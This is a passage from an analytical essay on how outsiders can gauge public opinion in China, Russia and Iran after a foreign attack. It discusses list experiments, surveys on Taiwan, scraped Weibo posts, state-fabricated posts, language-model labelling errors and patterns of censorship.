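The Castro result suggests that some of the Chinese gap may be due to miscounting, but Nicholson and Huang's own survey gives some reason to think that not all of it is. In 2018 they asked 1,602 internet users about trust in the central government and in local government, adding each to the same list of four items. Trust in the central government was 90.4% when they asked directly and 76.7% by list, a gap of 13.7 points. For local government the gap was 5.3 points. Carelessness should have affected both lists about equally, so the larger gap for the central government probably reflects greater caution about criticising it, although the difference is small for a method this noisy.

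The gap was even larger, at 22.6 points, on the removal of the limit on presidential terms. Nearly 60% of those who took a side said they supported it, but the list estimate of support was below half. So a majority of Chinese people may publicly endorse a decision that only a minority privately supports. The same could be true of a decision to retaliate or not to retaliate.

### Russian support for the war in Ukraine

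Chapkovski and Schaub came closer to the question of retaliation by asking about a war. For *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022), they surveyed 3,000 people on 4 April 2022, less than six weeks into the full-scale invasion. They recruited respondents through Toloka, a Russian website that pays users to do small tasks. When asked directly, 68% supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine, but the list experiment put support at 53%. Among the more cautious half of the sample, as measured by a question about willingness to take risks, the figures were 66% and 46%. Among the others, the two methods gave similar results. This pattern points to fear, unless cautious people also make more mistakes when counting the items on the list.

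The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than the country's population. Chapkovski and Schaub's published article, *Solid support or secret dissent* (2022), used new data from another online sample and put support at 71% when people were asked directly and 61% in a list experiment. People who relied on television for news hid their views more than others did. In a reply to critics, Chapkovski and Schaub suggest that some of these viewers wanted to conform to what they thought was the majority view.

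The article concludes that leaders could pursue peace without fearing a large popular backlash. The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a private majority still supported the war, and the question was about the actions of the armed forces, not about how people would react if the government stopped fighting. Some supporters might have accepted peace with relief, but others might have been angry, and a few of those might have had weapons and followers.

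### Which way the bias runs

In Russia in 2022, the hawkish answer was the safe one, so direct questions exaggerated support for force. After an attack, the safe answer depends on what the government has decided. People who would rather let the matter drop will keep quiet if state media are demanding punishment. But if the leaders have chosen restraint, demanding retaliation means criticizing them, so people who want it have a reason to hide their view.

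Suppose half the public privately want retaliation, and 15% of the public will change their answer to fit the official line, whichever way it goes. A poll would show 65% support for retaliation when the government called for revenge and 35% when it chose restraint. A foreign analyst would see support fall by 30 points even though nobody had changed their mind.

The wording of a question matters for the same reason. People can express patriotism by saying the country should retaliate, but saying they would think less of the government if it did nothing means criticising it, so they will probably understate their disapproval. Yet this disapproval is what could limit leaders' choices. The experiments on backing down partly avoid this problem because they compare groups who answer the same question about different government actions. The comparison still works if everyone hides the same amount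 of disapproval, but it understates the penalty for weakness if people hide more when the government has behaved worse.

Private opinion is also harder to recover because people conform to their friends and colleagues as well as to the government. Someone whose colleagues are furious may demand revenge even if the official line is calm. A list experiment could help if researchers added a military response to the list, included a placebo item, and repeated the survey as the official line changed. But most list experiments in autocracies have measured support for the regime, which is a poor substitute for measuring demand for retaliation, since people who detest the government can still want it to retaliate and those who admire it can trust its decision to wait.

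### What Chinese respondents say about force

Most of the recent survey questions about using force concern Taiwan. The Carter Center, an American charity, and Emory University run a twice-yearly survey called China Pulse. *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports answers from 2,506 adults, collected between October 2025 and January 2026. The respondents came from a Chinese company's panel, with quotas for age, gender and region. 38% agreed that Taiwan should not be unified by force under any circumstances, and 45% disagreed.

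Opinion seems to have hardened quickly. In a pilot of 1,428 people the previous summer, 51% had agreed and 29% had disagreed. An earlier Carter Center and Emory survey, described in The Star's *Most mainland Chinese citizens oppose use of force to unify with Taiwan* (2025), found that 55% agreed with a similar statement. Unlike the pilot, the main survey explicitly offered "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer. That is unlikely to explain the shift, because the share of people who took neither side didn't grow. But the respondents were panel volunteers, not a random sample, and different volunteers may have answered each time.

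Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification but refuses to rule out force. Agreeing with the statement therefore formally contradicted official policy, yet between 38% and 55% of respondents agreed. This suggests that direct surveys in China pick up more than the official line, although some respondents may have thought that a peaceful answer was the approved one.

The same respondents gave very different answers depending on how much force the researchers described. If Taiwan formally declared independence, 81% would support limited operations against offshore islands and 62% would support economic sanctions, but only 32% would support a full-scale attack. Half thought force would only make the Taiwan issue worse, and 24% disagreed. Zeller and colleagues contrast the 32% with surveys from 2020 and 2021 in which 58% considered a full-scale invasion acceptable.

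A declaration of independence is a provocation, so these answers are better evidence about retaliation than answers to general questions about unification. They suggest that many people would want a military response but accept a small one. Still, most respondents consider Taiwan part of their country, and nobody in the scenario had killed any Chinese citizens.

The survey also covered trade. *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports that the public would make sacrifices in a new trade war rather than give in. A government can use such findings to defend a decision it has already made. In 2018 Beijing invited public comment on how to respond to American tariffs, then justified its own tariffs by saying that public opinion was on its side (*Public responses to foreign protectionism*, 2023).

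The Chinese Citizens' Global Perception Survey has asked about foreign policy every year since 2023. Reza Hasmath, a political scientist at the University of Alberta who leads it, argues in The Diplomat's *China's Taiwan Dilemma* that enthusiasm for a military solution is waning. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 7. The share choosing 4 fell from 22% in 2024 to 19% in 2025, and the share choosing 7 stayed at 15%. Hasmath counts a 4 as moderate support, but it is the midpoint of the scale, and people may choose it because they are undecided or cautious. A drop of three percentage points in that group is weak evidence that the public has softened, especially since the article doesn't give the sample size.

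The figures can even support the opposite emphasis. If 10% to 12% of people chose each of the three lowest scores, as Hasmath seems to mean, 45% to 51% chose a score above the midpoint. Direct talks with Taiwan were still more popular, with 46% choosing 5 or 6 alone. Many respondents evidently liked both options, so support for diplomacy doesn't show that people reject force. When the same survey asked whether China should intervene in the war in Ukraine, 39% chose the midpoint, according to The Diplomat's *What Public Opinion Reveals About China’s Approach to Global Conflicts*.

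A telephone poll in spring 2025 had a stronger sampling method. The polling firm NORC dialled random numbers across mainland China for the Carter Center and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, and completed 1,002 interviews. But the sponsors left out questions about using force against Taiwan because of "polling sensitivities", according to Brookings' *Chinese citizens’ affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict*. The poll found that 57% saw a military conflict with the United States over Taiwan as a major threat to China. People who fear a war may still want to retaliate if attacked, so this finding doesn't show what respondents would want after an attack.

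### Iran in 2026

Pollsters in China can at least reach people, but outsiders could hardly reach Iranians during the blackout that followed the attack on Iran in February 2026. Kurzman (2026), a sociologist at the University of North Carolina, wrote on 23 April in *What We Still Don’t Know About Iran, and Why It Matters* that there was still no systematic information on opinion inside the country. Kurzman reports that ordinary people could not receive calls from abroad and that landline calls out were expensive. A gigabyte of data through software that bypassed the blackout cost more than the average monthly income, and possessing a smuggled satellite phone was punishable by death.

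Officials and prominent supporters of the government had special SIM cards with unrestricted internet access. An online poll that reached Iran in March would therefore have overrepresented people connected to the state. Weighting the sample by age or education would not have corrected this, since a young graduate with a government SIM card may think quite differently from one without. A list experiment, which lets people hide their answers from the pollster, would not have helped either, because the pollster still couldn't have contacted the people who were missing from the sample.

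Members of the Iranian diaspora were vocal and divided about the war, and Kurzman noticed that they tended to think Iranians at home shared their own views. He suspected this reflected which people in Iran they managed to reach.

He then asked readers to imagine two possibilities. In one, Iranians overwhelmingly supported the war. Security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, and peaceful routes to change were closed, so people may have welcomed a shock from outside. In the other, few supported it, even among the government's opponents. Iran ranks among the most nationalistic societies in the World Values Survey, American forces had bombed an elementary school and killed more than a hundred children, and people feared for their families. Kurzman asked supporters and opponents of the war whether they would change their minds if most Iranians disagreed with them. He stressed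 that neither he nor anyone else knew what Iranians thought, but he guessed that those inside the country were as divided as those outside, and that views had become more negative as the violence continued.

A reliable poll showing that most Iranians welcomed the attack would have told a forecaster more about whether Iran's leaders had to retaliate than one showing that most hated it. If most people had welcomed the attack, public pressure would have been a poor explanation for any retaliation, and the forecaster would have had to look to the Revolutionary Guards, deterrence or the leaders' own wishes. If most had hated it, they might have wanted revenge, or they might have wanted their government to do whatever would stop the bombs. The pollster would have needed to ask separately whether people wanted retaliation and what they would do if it never came.

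Polls taken in other countries do not measure Iranian opinion. Pew Research Center's *Israelis, Palestinians, Americans See War in Iran Differently* (2026) draws on interviews with about 1,000 people in Israel and a similar number in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, conducted between late March and early May, and on three surveys of Americans. China Pulse, a survey of Chinese opinion, added a question on Iran in its second wave, according to U.S.-China Perception Monitor's *What China Actually Thinks*.

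A poll taken since internet access began to return can show what Iranians think now, but it is less reliable on what they wanted in March. By the time of such a poll, they had lived through weeks of bombing and a change of supreme leader, and they knew how their government had responded. Kuran observed that people who join a successful revolution tend to exaggerate how early they turned against the old order. Iranians describing how they felt in the first days of the war have similar reasons to change their account, and those reasons depend on who is in power when they are polled.

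## What scraped social-media posts show, and whose views they are

Surveys take weeks, and pollsters leave out questions that might get them into trouble. Social-media posts appear within minutes of an attack, and a scraper, a program that copies posts automatically, can collect thousands in an hour. An analyst who treats those posts as the public mood assumes four things: that people who post resemble people who don't, that they mean what they write, that the posts still visible resemble the posts people wrote, and that whoever sorts the posts, human or machine, understands irony and coded language. All four assumptions are doubtful in China, and the first is the hardest to correct for.

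### Choosing and capturing posts

Where an analyst looks for posts can change the answer. A keyword search misses people who avoid the obvious words, as many do on a censored platform, and following a fixed list of accounts finds only the people those accounts attract. In 2016 the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper, published an editorial defending the party's "guidance of public opinion". Among comments that took a side, 82% on the newspaper's website supported the practice, compared with 30% on Weibo, according to *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017).

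A scraper has to copy posts before censors delete them, and many sensitive posts disappear within a day. Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, describe one of the more careful attempts. From 18 April to 9 May 2022, their system watched 165 government and media accounts on Weibo. It copied each new post and its top 20 comments every five minutes for a day, then once a day for ten days. This caught many comments that a later search would have missed, but not those that Weibo blocked before publication or removed within minutes. The system also didn't record reposts or the text of comments below the first page. The accounts had 12.7 million followers on average, and people may write differently where fewer officials are watching.

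A change to Weibo during the project showed how easily an analyst can misread the volume of posts. At noon on 28 April, 16 minutes after announcing the change, Weibo began to show every commenter's province or country. Top comments from users in China on posts about particular provinces fell from an average of 8.21 per post to 0.42, and a smaller share of them were critical. Yang and Xu attribute this mainly to the abuse that commenters began to receive from people in other provinces. An analyst who took online criticism as a measure of discontent would have wrongly reported that people had become happier with local government overnight. The location labels also showed that some commenters lived abroad, and their comments on posts about international affairs briefly rose from 0.41 to 0.78 per post.

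Foreign researchers depend on what platforms let them see. Yang and Xu could compare commenters before and after the change only because Weibo mistakenly showed locations on older comments for about 12 hours. A platform can also restrict access, for instance by requiring a login tied to a Chinese phone number, cutting the number of search results or blocking foreign connections. There doesn't seem to be a good public measure of how much access outsiders have lost. If a platform restricted access during a crisis, a scraper would collect fewer angry posts, and a foreign embassy might conclude that people were calming down. Analysts can guard against this by recording how many pages the scraper tried and failed to load.

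### Sorting the posts

Human coders usually label a sample of posts, and then either a program trained on their labels or a large language model labels the rest. Language models agree with people fairly often on simple questions. In *Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy* (2025), a model tuned on hand-labelled examples judged the sentiment of Chinese comments about relations with the United States with 88.4% accuracy.

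A model can label most comments correctly and still get the totals wrong. *Unpacking Discourses on Childbirth and Parenthood in Popular Social Media Platforms* (2025) compared a model's labels with human ones on 1,000 Chinese comments. In a trial, the model labelled 80.8% of them correctly, compared with about 93% of Japanese and Korean comments. Human coders found 140 of the Chinese comments favourable to having children, while the model found 187, a third more. Accuracy on Chinese comments rose to 88.4% in the full study.

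Irony causes more trouble. For *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), Hong, Ma and colleagues collected indirect and mocking comments from four Chinese platforms and had eight language models draft multiple-choice questions about their meaning. Human annotators removed or repaired the faulty questions, leaving 4,735. Each model then answered questions that other models had drafted. The models averaged 68.7% and the best scored 81.4%, while people scored 90.8% on a sample. The models often noticed that a comment was ironic but mistook its target or the writer's attitude. After an attack, a comment such as "our spokesman has condemned them again, they must be terrified" mocks the government for weakness. A model that took the foreign attacker as the target would count it as support for the official line. Hong and colleagues chose these comments because they were easy to misread, so models should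 make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones.

Some writers disguise the words themselves. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews on Google Maps. "Newspaper eat" translates two characters that sound like the Chinese for "not tasty" said quickly. They tested five models on spotting reviews that used such tricks. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of coded reviews found with the share of flagged reviews that were in fact coded, ranged from 0.46 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Only 19 of 5,391 restaurant reviews in an initial check used coded language. Political posts probably use more of it, since the people writing them have more to fear. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, found that models did better, including on 800 coded Chinese reviews, when their instructions listed the ways people disguise meaning.

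Newer models have not removed the problem. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models on 18 general tasks, none of which used Chinese political posts. The best F1 score was about 0.76 for identifying a writer's stance and 0.60 for classifying implicit hate. The paper also tested a cheaper kind of model that chooses from a fixed set of labels and reports its confidence. On most tasks its confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy, but when judging empathy it was highly confident but did little better than chance. An analyst therefore needs to check any model against human labels on the exact question being studied.

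If the analyst knows how often the classifier errs, simple arithmetic can correct the total. Let *s* be the true share of posts that demand retaliation, *h* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other posts that it flags by mistake. The share it reports is then

*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Suppose 10% of posts really demand retaliation, and the classifier catches 85% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It reports 8.5% + 9% = 17.5%. Knowing both error rates, the analyst can work back to the true figure:

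(0.175 − 0.10) / (0.85 − 0.10) = 10%

But people may become more sarcastic during a crisis. If the classifier now wrongly flags 20% of the posts that don't demand retaliation, it flags 26.5% of all posts, and the old correction reduces this to an estimate of 22%. Demands for retaliation then seem to have more than doubled, although their share hasn't changed. The analyst has to label a new sample by hand after the attack, because error rates measured in quieter times may no longer hold.

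### The people who never post

Even if every post is sorted correctly, the posts represent only the people who wrote them. Suppose 300 people in a town of 1,000 want retaliation. One in ten of them posts about it, and so does one in fifty of the other 700. The posters are then 30 people who want retaliation and 14 who don't, so 68% of posters want it, compared with 30% of the town. If the 30 write five posts each and the 14 write one each, 91% of the posts demand retaliation.

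Counting each person once brings the figure down from 91% to 68%. Getting from 68% to 30% requires knowing what people who don't post think, and the data doesn't include them. Weibo's location labels let a researcher weight posters by province, but this helps only if posters think like the people in their province who don't post.

People who post about foreign policy probably don't represent the population as a whole. Wang and Li (2024), in *The Commercialization of Cyber Nationalism in China*, report that intellectuals who oppose extreme nationalism keep quiet because hardliners may attack them as unpatriotic. CSIS reports that richer and better-educated people were less nationalistic in Pan and Xu's surveys. Those surveys were conducted online, so the internet has many moderate users, but an analyst who reads only posts may rarely come across them. There doesn't seem to be a direct comparison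 between people who post about foreign policy and the whole population, though one would help a great deal.

### Posts written for the government

Many people suspect that the state pays for nationalist posts. The best evidence on what it does pay for is a leak from December 2014, when an anonymous blogger released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. King and colleagues extracted 43,757 posts that commentators had reported to the office as completed work. Nearly all the posts came from government offices, and there was no sign that commentators were paid per post. Their popular name, the "fifty-cent party", comes from a rumour that they earned half a yuan for each one.

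About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as praise for China, its history or its revolutionary heroes. Another 14% praised the government or made suggestions without arguing with anyone. Almost none argued with critics or taunted foreign countries, and none did in a hand-read sample of 200.

The posts came in bursts. After deadly riots in Xinjiang in the summer of 2013, the district office sent out an email at 5.30 p.m. identifying the violence as terrorism. By 8 p.m. it had reported hundreds of new posts, apparently on subjects such as local economic development and Xi Jinping's "China Dream". The emails don't state the aim, but King and colleagues infer from the posts' content and timing that it is to change the subject when people might gather to protest.

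To see whether other places did the same, the researchers looked for similar accounts in a random sample of 100 counties, picking those that had responded to a county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer. Of these accounts' posts, 64% were cheerleading and about 4% taunted foreign countries. The researchers then messaged some of the owners, without revealing that they were researchers, and asked whether they had experience in opinion guidance. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known commentators from the leak and 19% of ordinary users.

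Their best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, rests on several steps of scaling up:

1. The leak contained 30,215 posts from one year. About a fifth of the suspected accounts in Zhanggong appeared in it, so the researchers multiplied by roughly five, to 154,216.
2. This came to 0.531 posts per internet user in the district. Applied to the province, that rate gave 10.65 million posts.
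3. They divided the 10.65 million by the number of internet users in the province and multiplied by the 618 million in the whole country.

The calculation uses about 20 million internet users for the province in the second step but 14.68 million in the third. Keeping the rate of 0.531 throughout would give about 328 million posts. A bigger uncertainty is whether Zhanggong is typical of the country, since it has an unusually rich revolutionary history. The researchers estimate that 212 million of the posts were on commercial sites, or about one in 380 of the roughly 80 billion posts in all. Fabricated posts would therefore matter mostly when many of them appear at once.

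These findings make it less likely that a wave of posts attacking a foreign country came from local propaganda offices. King and colleagues also examined posts by people accused by other users of belonging to the fifty-cent party, and 29% of those posts taunted foreign countries. The few accused people they could identify were very unlikely to be real members, and one was a blogger known for sincere nationalism. But the data are more than a decade old, and the researchers warn that other bodies, such as the Communist Youth League, may also fabricate posts, and that their posts may differ from those of the propaganda offices.

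The state's posts could also mislead an analyst who knows all this. The largest burst in the leak, more than 18,000 posts around a spring festival for honouring the dead, praised veterans and martyrs. If a missile killed forty soldiers and the leaders wanted to let the matter drop, they might order similar tributes to distract people from demanding revenge. An analyst who searched scraped posts for "heroes" and "martyrs" would see what looked like a surge of nationalism, although the government had ordered the posts to calm people down.

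### Posts written for money

Other nationalist posts come from people who want an audience. Wang and Li describe a business in which independent accounts use hostility to foreigners to attract viewers, and platforms profit from the traffic. Rumours about Japan draw viewers especially reliably, such as videos claiming that Japanese schools in China are modern versions of the foreign "concessions" of the colonial era. The state has tolerated the business as long as it doesn't cause unrest or undermine official media.

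The limits on nationalist posts became visible in June 2024, after a man with a knife attacked a Japanese woman and her child in Suzhou. Hu Youping, a Chinese woman who tried to stop him, died. Some users celebrated the attacker, and others called Hu a Japanese agent. Caixin Global's *Chinese social media platforms pledge crackdown on extreme nationalism after deadly attack* (2024) reported that Weibo removed 759 posts and banned 36 accounts. Those are small numbers for a platform with about 600 million monthly users. Tencent promised to act against content "inciting confrontation between China and Japan", according to Fortune's *China’s social media companies pledge to clamp down on anti-Japanese posts* (2024). China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that five platforms would keep punishing users who stirred up extreme nationalism to gain traffic. More platforms issued notices after a Japanese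 schoolboy was stabbed in Shenzhen that September.

State media kept stoking the same feelings. China Media Project's *China grapples with nationalism and fuels it* (2024) notes that the day after Tencent's promise, the state broadcaster promoted a story about Japan's wartime use of forged Chinese banknotes. An official account with more than 48 million followers shared it with an angry red face. A scraper running that week would have recorded both the official anger and the deletions, so the total would have been a poor measure of how people's feelings had changed.

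Commercial posts still contain some information. If videos attacking Japan keep drawing viewers, many people evidently want to watch them. But watching an angry video takes no effort or courage, and its maker may believe none of it. An account funded by advertising will also keep posting about an attack as long as the subject draws viewers, so a long wave of posts may show only that the subject still brings in advertising money.

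### Simulated respondents

Some researchers ask a language model to answer survey questions as a person of a given age, income and education, instead of studying posts. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, compared such answers with those of 2,000 real respondents to a large online survey in China. One question asked whether the rich deserve better medical care. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched 36% of the real answers overall and only 14% among people on low incomes, which is worse than random guessing. Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, matched 55% of the low-income group, but did so by giving nearly all of them the same answer. DeepSeek-R1 failed to give a usable answer 57% of the time on average, partly because it ran out of space and possibly because of censorship.

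Those models are now old, but newer ones may have the same weakness. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title using European survey data. A model may also have its own political leanings. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025), GPT-4o labelled some of DeepSeek-R1's answers anti-American but none of those from an American model, o3-mini-high. Calls for revenge on America from a Chinese model playing a Chinese citizen may therefore be repeated official language.

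The model was trained on text written before the attack, so its account of how people have reacted is only a guess. Giving it the latest posts would bring back all the problems of scraped data.

### What scraped posts are good for

Scraping is much better at tracking how posts change from hour to hour than at measuring opinion. A system like Yang and Xu's could show whether anger at a foreign country began before or after state media took up the subject, provided the platform's rules and the researchers' access stayed the same. It could also trace a rumour to the accounts that first spread it.

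Posts can also show whom people are angry with. A government would face very different pressure depending on whether people are angry at the attacker, at the army for failing to stop the attack, or at the leaders for not responding. Language models make mistakes when labelling the target of anger, so human coders should check those labels.

Posts calling for revenge don't show that leaders feel constrained, since they can appear whether or not leaders fear the public. Posts that blame leaders for restraint or propose a protest would be the most useful evidence, but outsiders are least likely to see them. Officials can ask the platforms for deleted posts and private messages, so they may be more or less worried than the public posts suggest. Officials' orders to the censors are a more direct sign of what worries them, because they are the officials' own decisions.

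## What patterns of censorship reveal

Officials rarely publish their instructions to censors, so outsiders mostly infer them from which posts disappear. A researcher copies posts soon after they go up, checks later which ones are gone, and looks for what the missing ones had in common. In a crisis, analysts often try to infer leaders' intentions from changes in censorship. If posts demanding a tough response have been vanishing for weeks and then suddenly stay up, they may conclude that the leaders want public anger to grow, perhaps to convince foreigners that the government can't back down.

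That conclusion depends on three claims: orders from the top determine what platforms delete, a drop in deletion is deliberate, and the drop is meant to build pressure. The evidence is fairly good for the first, at least on the most sensitive subjects, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

### Counting deleted posts

In *Censorship and Deletion Practices in Chinese Social Media* (2012), Bamman, O'Connor and Smith made one of the first large counts of deleted posts. They collected 56 million Weibo messages, later checked 1.3 million of them, and found that 212,583, or about 16%, had been deleted.

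People delete their own posts, and platforms delete spam, so a missing message is not necessarily a censored one. Bamman and his colleagues therefore looked for words associated with unusually high deletion rates. If 1,000 messages contain a politician's name, about 160 should be missing at the average rate. If 400 are missing, censors are probably targeting messages that contain the name. The researchers found a set of politically sensitive terms with unusually high deletion rates. They also found that messages from Tibet and Qinghai were deleted much more often than messages from eastern areas such as Beijing.

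The average deletion rate from quiet times is a poor baseline for measuring censorship in a crisis, because frightened people delete more of their own posts. For some years, Weibo's error messages helped distinguish these deletions from censorship. Requests for posts that the platform had removed returned "permission denied", while a message that the post did not exist usually meant that the author had deleted it.

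King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, looked beyond Weibo to blogs and discussion forums. During the first half of 2011, their system copied posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then revisited each page repeatedly. They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 subjects, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to an online video game, and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censored pages carried notices, for instance that the page had been deleted or was under investigation, so the researchers could tell censorship from a technical fault. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall. On three subjects that the team monitored almost continuously, most of the posts that censors removed were gone within 24 hours of posting.

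For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts wrote 1,200 posts and submitted them to 100 Chinese sites. The sites held back 40% for review, and 63% of those never appeared. The researchers' earlier study could not have observed this censorship, which affected about a quarter of the posts, because a scraper can copy only posts that appear.

Blocking posts before publication can make censorship seem to loosen when it has tightened, because a scraper collects only published posts. Suppose people write 100 angry posts, the platform blocks 50 before publication, and censors delete 10 of the other 50. A scraper measures a deletion rate of 20%, although 60% of the posts are gone. The next day people write another 100, the platform blocks 80, and censors delete 2 of the remaining 20. The measured rate falls to 10%, while the share of posts removed rises to 82%.

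Platforms can also restrict a post without removing it. The Committee to Protect Journalists' report *Challenged in China* notes that Weibo users often found that only they could see their posts. A scraper using another account would record such a post as missing. But if Weibo left a post visible and stopped people from sharing it, the scraper would record it as untouched.

Automated filtering has probably made deletion counts less reliable since these studies. King and colleagues thought in 2013 that censors had to do most of the work by hand, because no program was accurate enough. In March 2025 the technology site TechCrunch described a leaked database of 133,000 examples, apparently meant to help a large language model flag sensitive Chinese content on subjects including military movements and Taiwan. The leak did not show who had built the system or whether any platform used it. In a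 review of research on information control, Talgatova (2026) lists algorithmic moderation among the changes the field still has to keep up with.

### What censors remove

King and colleagues found that censors cared less about criticism than about the possibility of people acting together. They identified 87 periods when the number of posts on a subject jumped far above normal, and compared the share of posts censored during each period with the share censored at other times. The share rose by 27 percentage points on average when the subject was an event with potential for collective action, such as a protest. It fell by 1 point for government policies and by 4 for other news.

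Censors removed about 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, but only about 10% of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. In both groups, whether a post supported or criticised the state made no measurable difference to its chance of removal. Censors even worked hard to delete a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had set off panic buying after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

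The 2014 experiment was a stronger test of this. The researchers randomly assigned accounts to post for or against the government, about events that did or did not involve collective action. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticising the government made almost no difference, even when the post named a leader.

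King and colleagues defined collective-action events broadly enough to include nationalist subjects that had led to protests before. A foreign attack would very likely qualify, so their theory predicts heavy deletion after an attack whatever the leaders intend to do about the attacker. Heavy deletion is therefore weak evidence of the leaders' intentions. Toleration would be more surprising and might reveal more. The experiment didn't directly test how censors respond to a foreign attack, because its four collective-action events were all domestic: a village land dispute, a Tibetan woman's self-immolation, an album by Ai Weiwei and a deadly clash in Xinjiang.

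Other researchers doubt that censors tolerate criticism so readily. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the posts in the 2013 study coincided with official campaigns that asked the public to criticise policy proposals. Censors may have spared those posts because the government had invited them. Gueorguiev and Malesky still accept a more conservative version of the original finding. Their objection matters here because governments don't invite people to call them cowardly for failing to retaliate, so censors may be less willing to spare such posts.

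*Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) separates complaints about the government's performance from challenges to the party's rule, and finds that censorship is far more likely when a post combines the two. After a missile strike, for example, a post arguing that a party which can't defend the country has no right to govern it would be much more likely to be censored than one complaining only that the air defences failed. An analyst who counted both as "criticism of the government" could miss that censors were deleting the posts leaders fear most.

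Censors also leave up a lot of material about protest. Qin, Stromberg and Wu examined 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions about protests, strikes and corruption. They argue that the government weighs the danger of such posts against what it can learn from them. Toleration may therefore mean only that officials are still judging how much of a threat public anger poses.

### Inside Weibo's censorship department

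A former Weibo employee gave the Committee to Protect Journalists several hundred pages of instructions that managers had written for the company's censors between April 2011 and late 2014. CPJ's *The business of censorship* (2016) describes a censorship department of about 150 people. An algorithm flagged suspicious posts, and staff used the latest instructions to decide what to do with them.

The instructions to censors were often more precise than a count of deletions could show. In January 2013, journalists at the newspaper *Southern Weekly* protested that officials had rewritten its new year editorial. Managers told censors to remove attacks on the provincial propaganda chief and calls for his resignation, but to leave ordinary negative posts alone. Four days later, the order was mainly to stop people sharing posts about the affair and to hide those that attacked the party or called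 for protests. It included the instruction "Do not overkill." During a taxi strike in Hangzhou in August 2012, censors let the news circulate but had orders to hide posts that appealed to other cities and to report whoever wrote them first.

Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, used 2012 entries from the same logs to test what predicted an order to report a user to the authorities. The user's influence was the strongest predictor, and managers' descriptions of the content as extreme, inciting or widely shared also mattered. Whether the content concerned collective action, criticism of the government or local corruption made no significant difference. When a rumour spread that the television host Yang Lan was an American citizen, censors had orders to delete the posts of "small users" and report the "big" ones.

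This result contradicts King and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because deleting a post and reporting its author are separate decisions. Gallagher and Miller also cite an official manual on managing opinion that explains why officials are interested in prominent users. In more than 30 viral incidents in 2011 and 2012, 305 people wrote about two-thirds of the posts that drew more than 500 shares. After an attack, the silencing or detention of a few dozen commentators could therefore reveal more about official worries than a hundred thousand deleted posts, and would be easier for outsiders to check.

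The logs also show what officials wanted to know. In April 2012, after the party had suspended the prominent politician Bo Xilai from its Politburo, Weibo had to report three times a day how many posts about him it had censored, how many of them supported him and whether any influential users did. In the next day's instructions, officials asked how many opposed the leadership's handling of the case. Similar figures after a foreign attack, showing how many people called the leaders weak, would be much better evidence of domestic pressure than anything a scraper could collect, but outsiders would be unlikely to see them for years.

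### The 2012 dispute with Japan

Japan controls a group of small islands that it calls the Senkakus and China calls the Diaoyus. On 15 August 2012, Japanese police arrested Hong Kong activists who had landed there, and Japan deported them two days later. Protests followed in several Chinese cities on 19 August. Larger, more violent protests came in September, after the Japanese government bought some of the islands from their private owner.

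Cairns and Carlson (2016), in *Real-world Islands in a Social Media Sea*, measured both opinion and censorship on Weibo during those two months. They sampled posts that the WeiboScope project at the University of Hong Kong had collected from more than 40,000 influential accounts. Human coders and software sorted the posts by the feelings they expressed, so the researchers could see which feelings the authorities allowed people to express, and when.

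Much of the harshest language was aimed at the Chinese government, so angry posts about Japan don't necessarily show that the public is rallying behind Beijing. This is also some of the best evidence that a foreign dispute can lead people to blame their own leaders, which must happen before public anger can limit those leaders' options. The sample covers only influential users, so it can't show how many people felt this way.

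Censorship stayed high across subjects for most of the dispute but fell sharply on 18 August, the day before the first big wave of protests. Anger at Beijing peaked that same day. If leaders had feared that criticism, one would expect them to have deleted the most then.

Cairns and Carlson offer three explanations. The first is audience costs. Beijing could make its position more credible to Tokyo by letting foreigners see that the public would punish weakness. The second is a safety valve, in which officials let people vent so that the anger passes. The third is that some members of the elite agreed with the protesters and didn't want to silence them.

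Each explanation suggests something different about what leaders would do next. A government that allows public anger so that Tokyo will see it makes it harder for itself to back down, whereas one that allows it so that people can vent is trying to make sure it can still back down. If members of the elite share the anger, leaders may face pressure from their own colleagues, or may want a confrontation themselves.

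The safety-valve explanation seems to fit the brief drop in censorship slightly better than the signaling one. A government trying to impress Tokyo would have had more reason to tolerate angry posts in September, after the Japanese purchase had raised the stakes, yet censorship was high for most of the crisis. But officials may have meant to send a signal in August and then lost their nerve when crowds gathered, and the data would look much the same.

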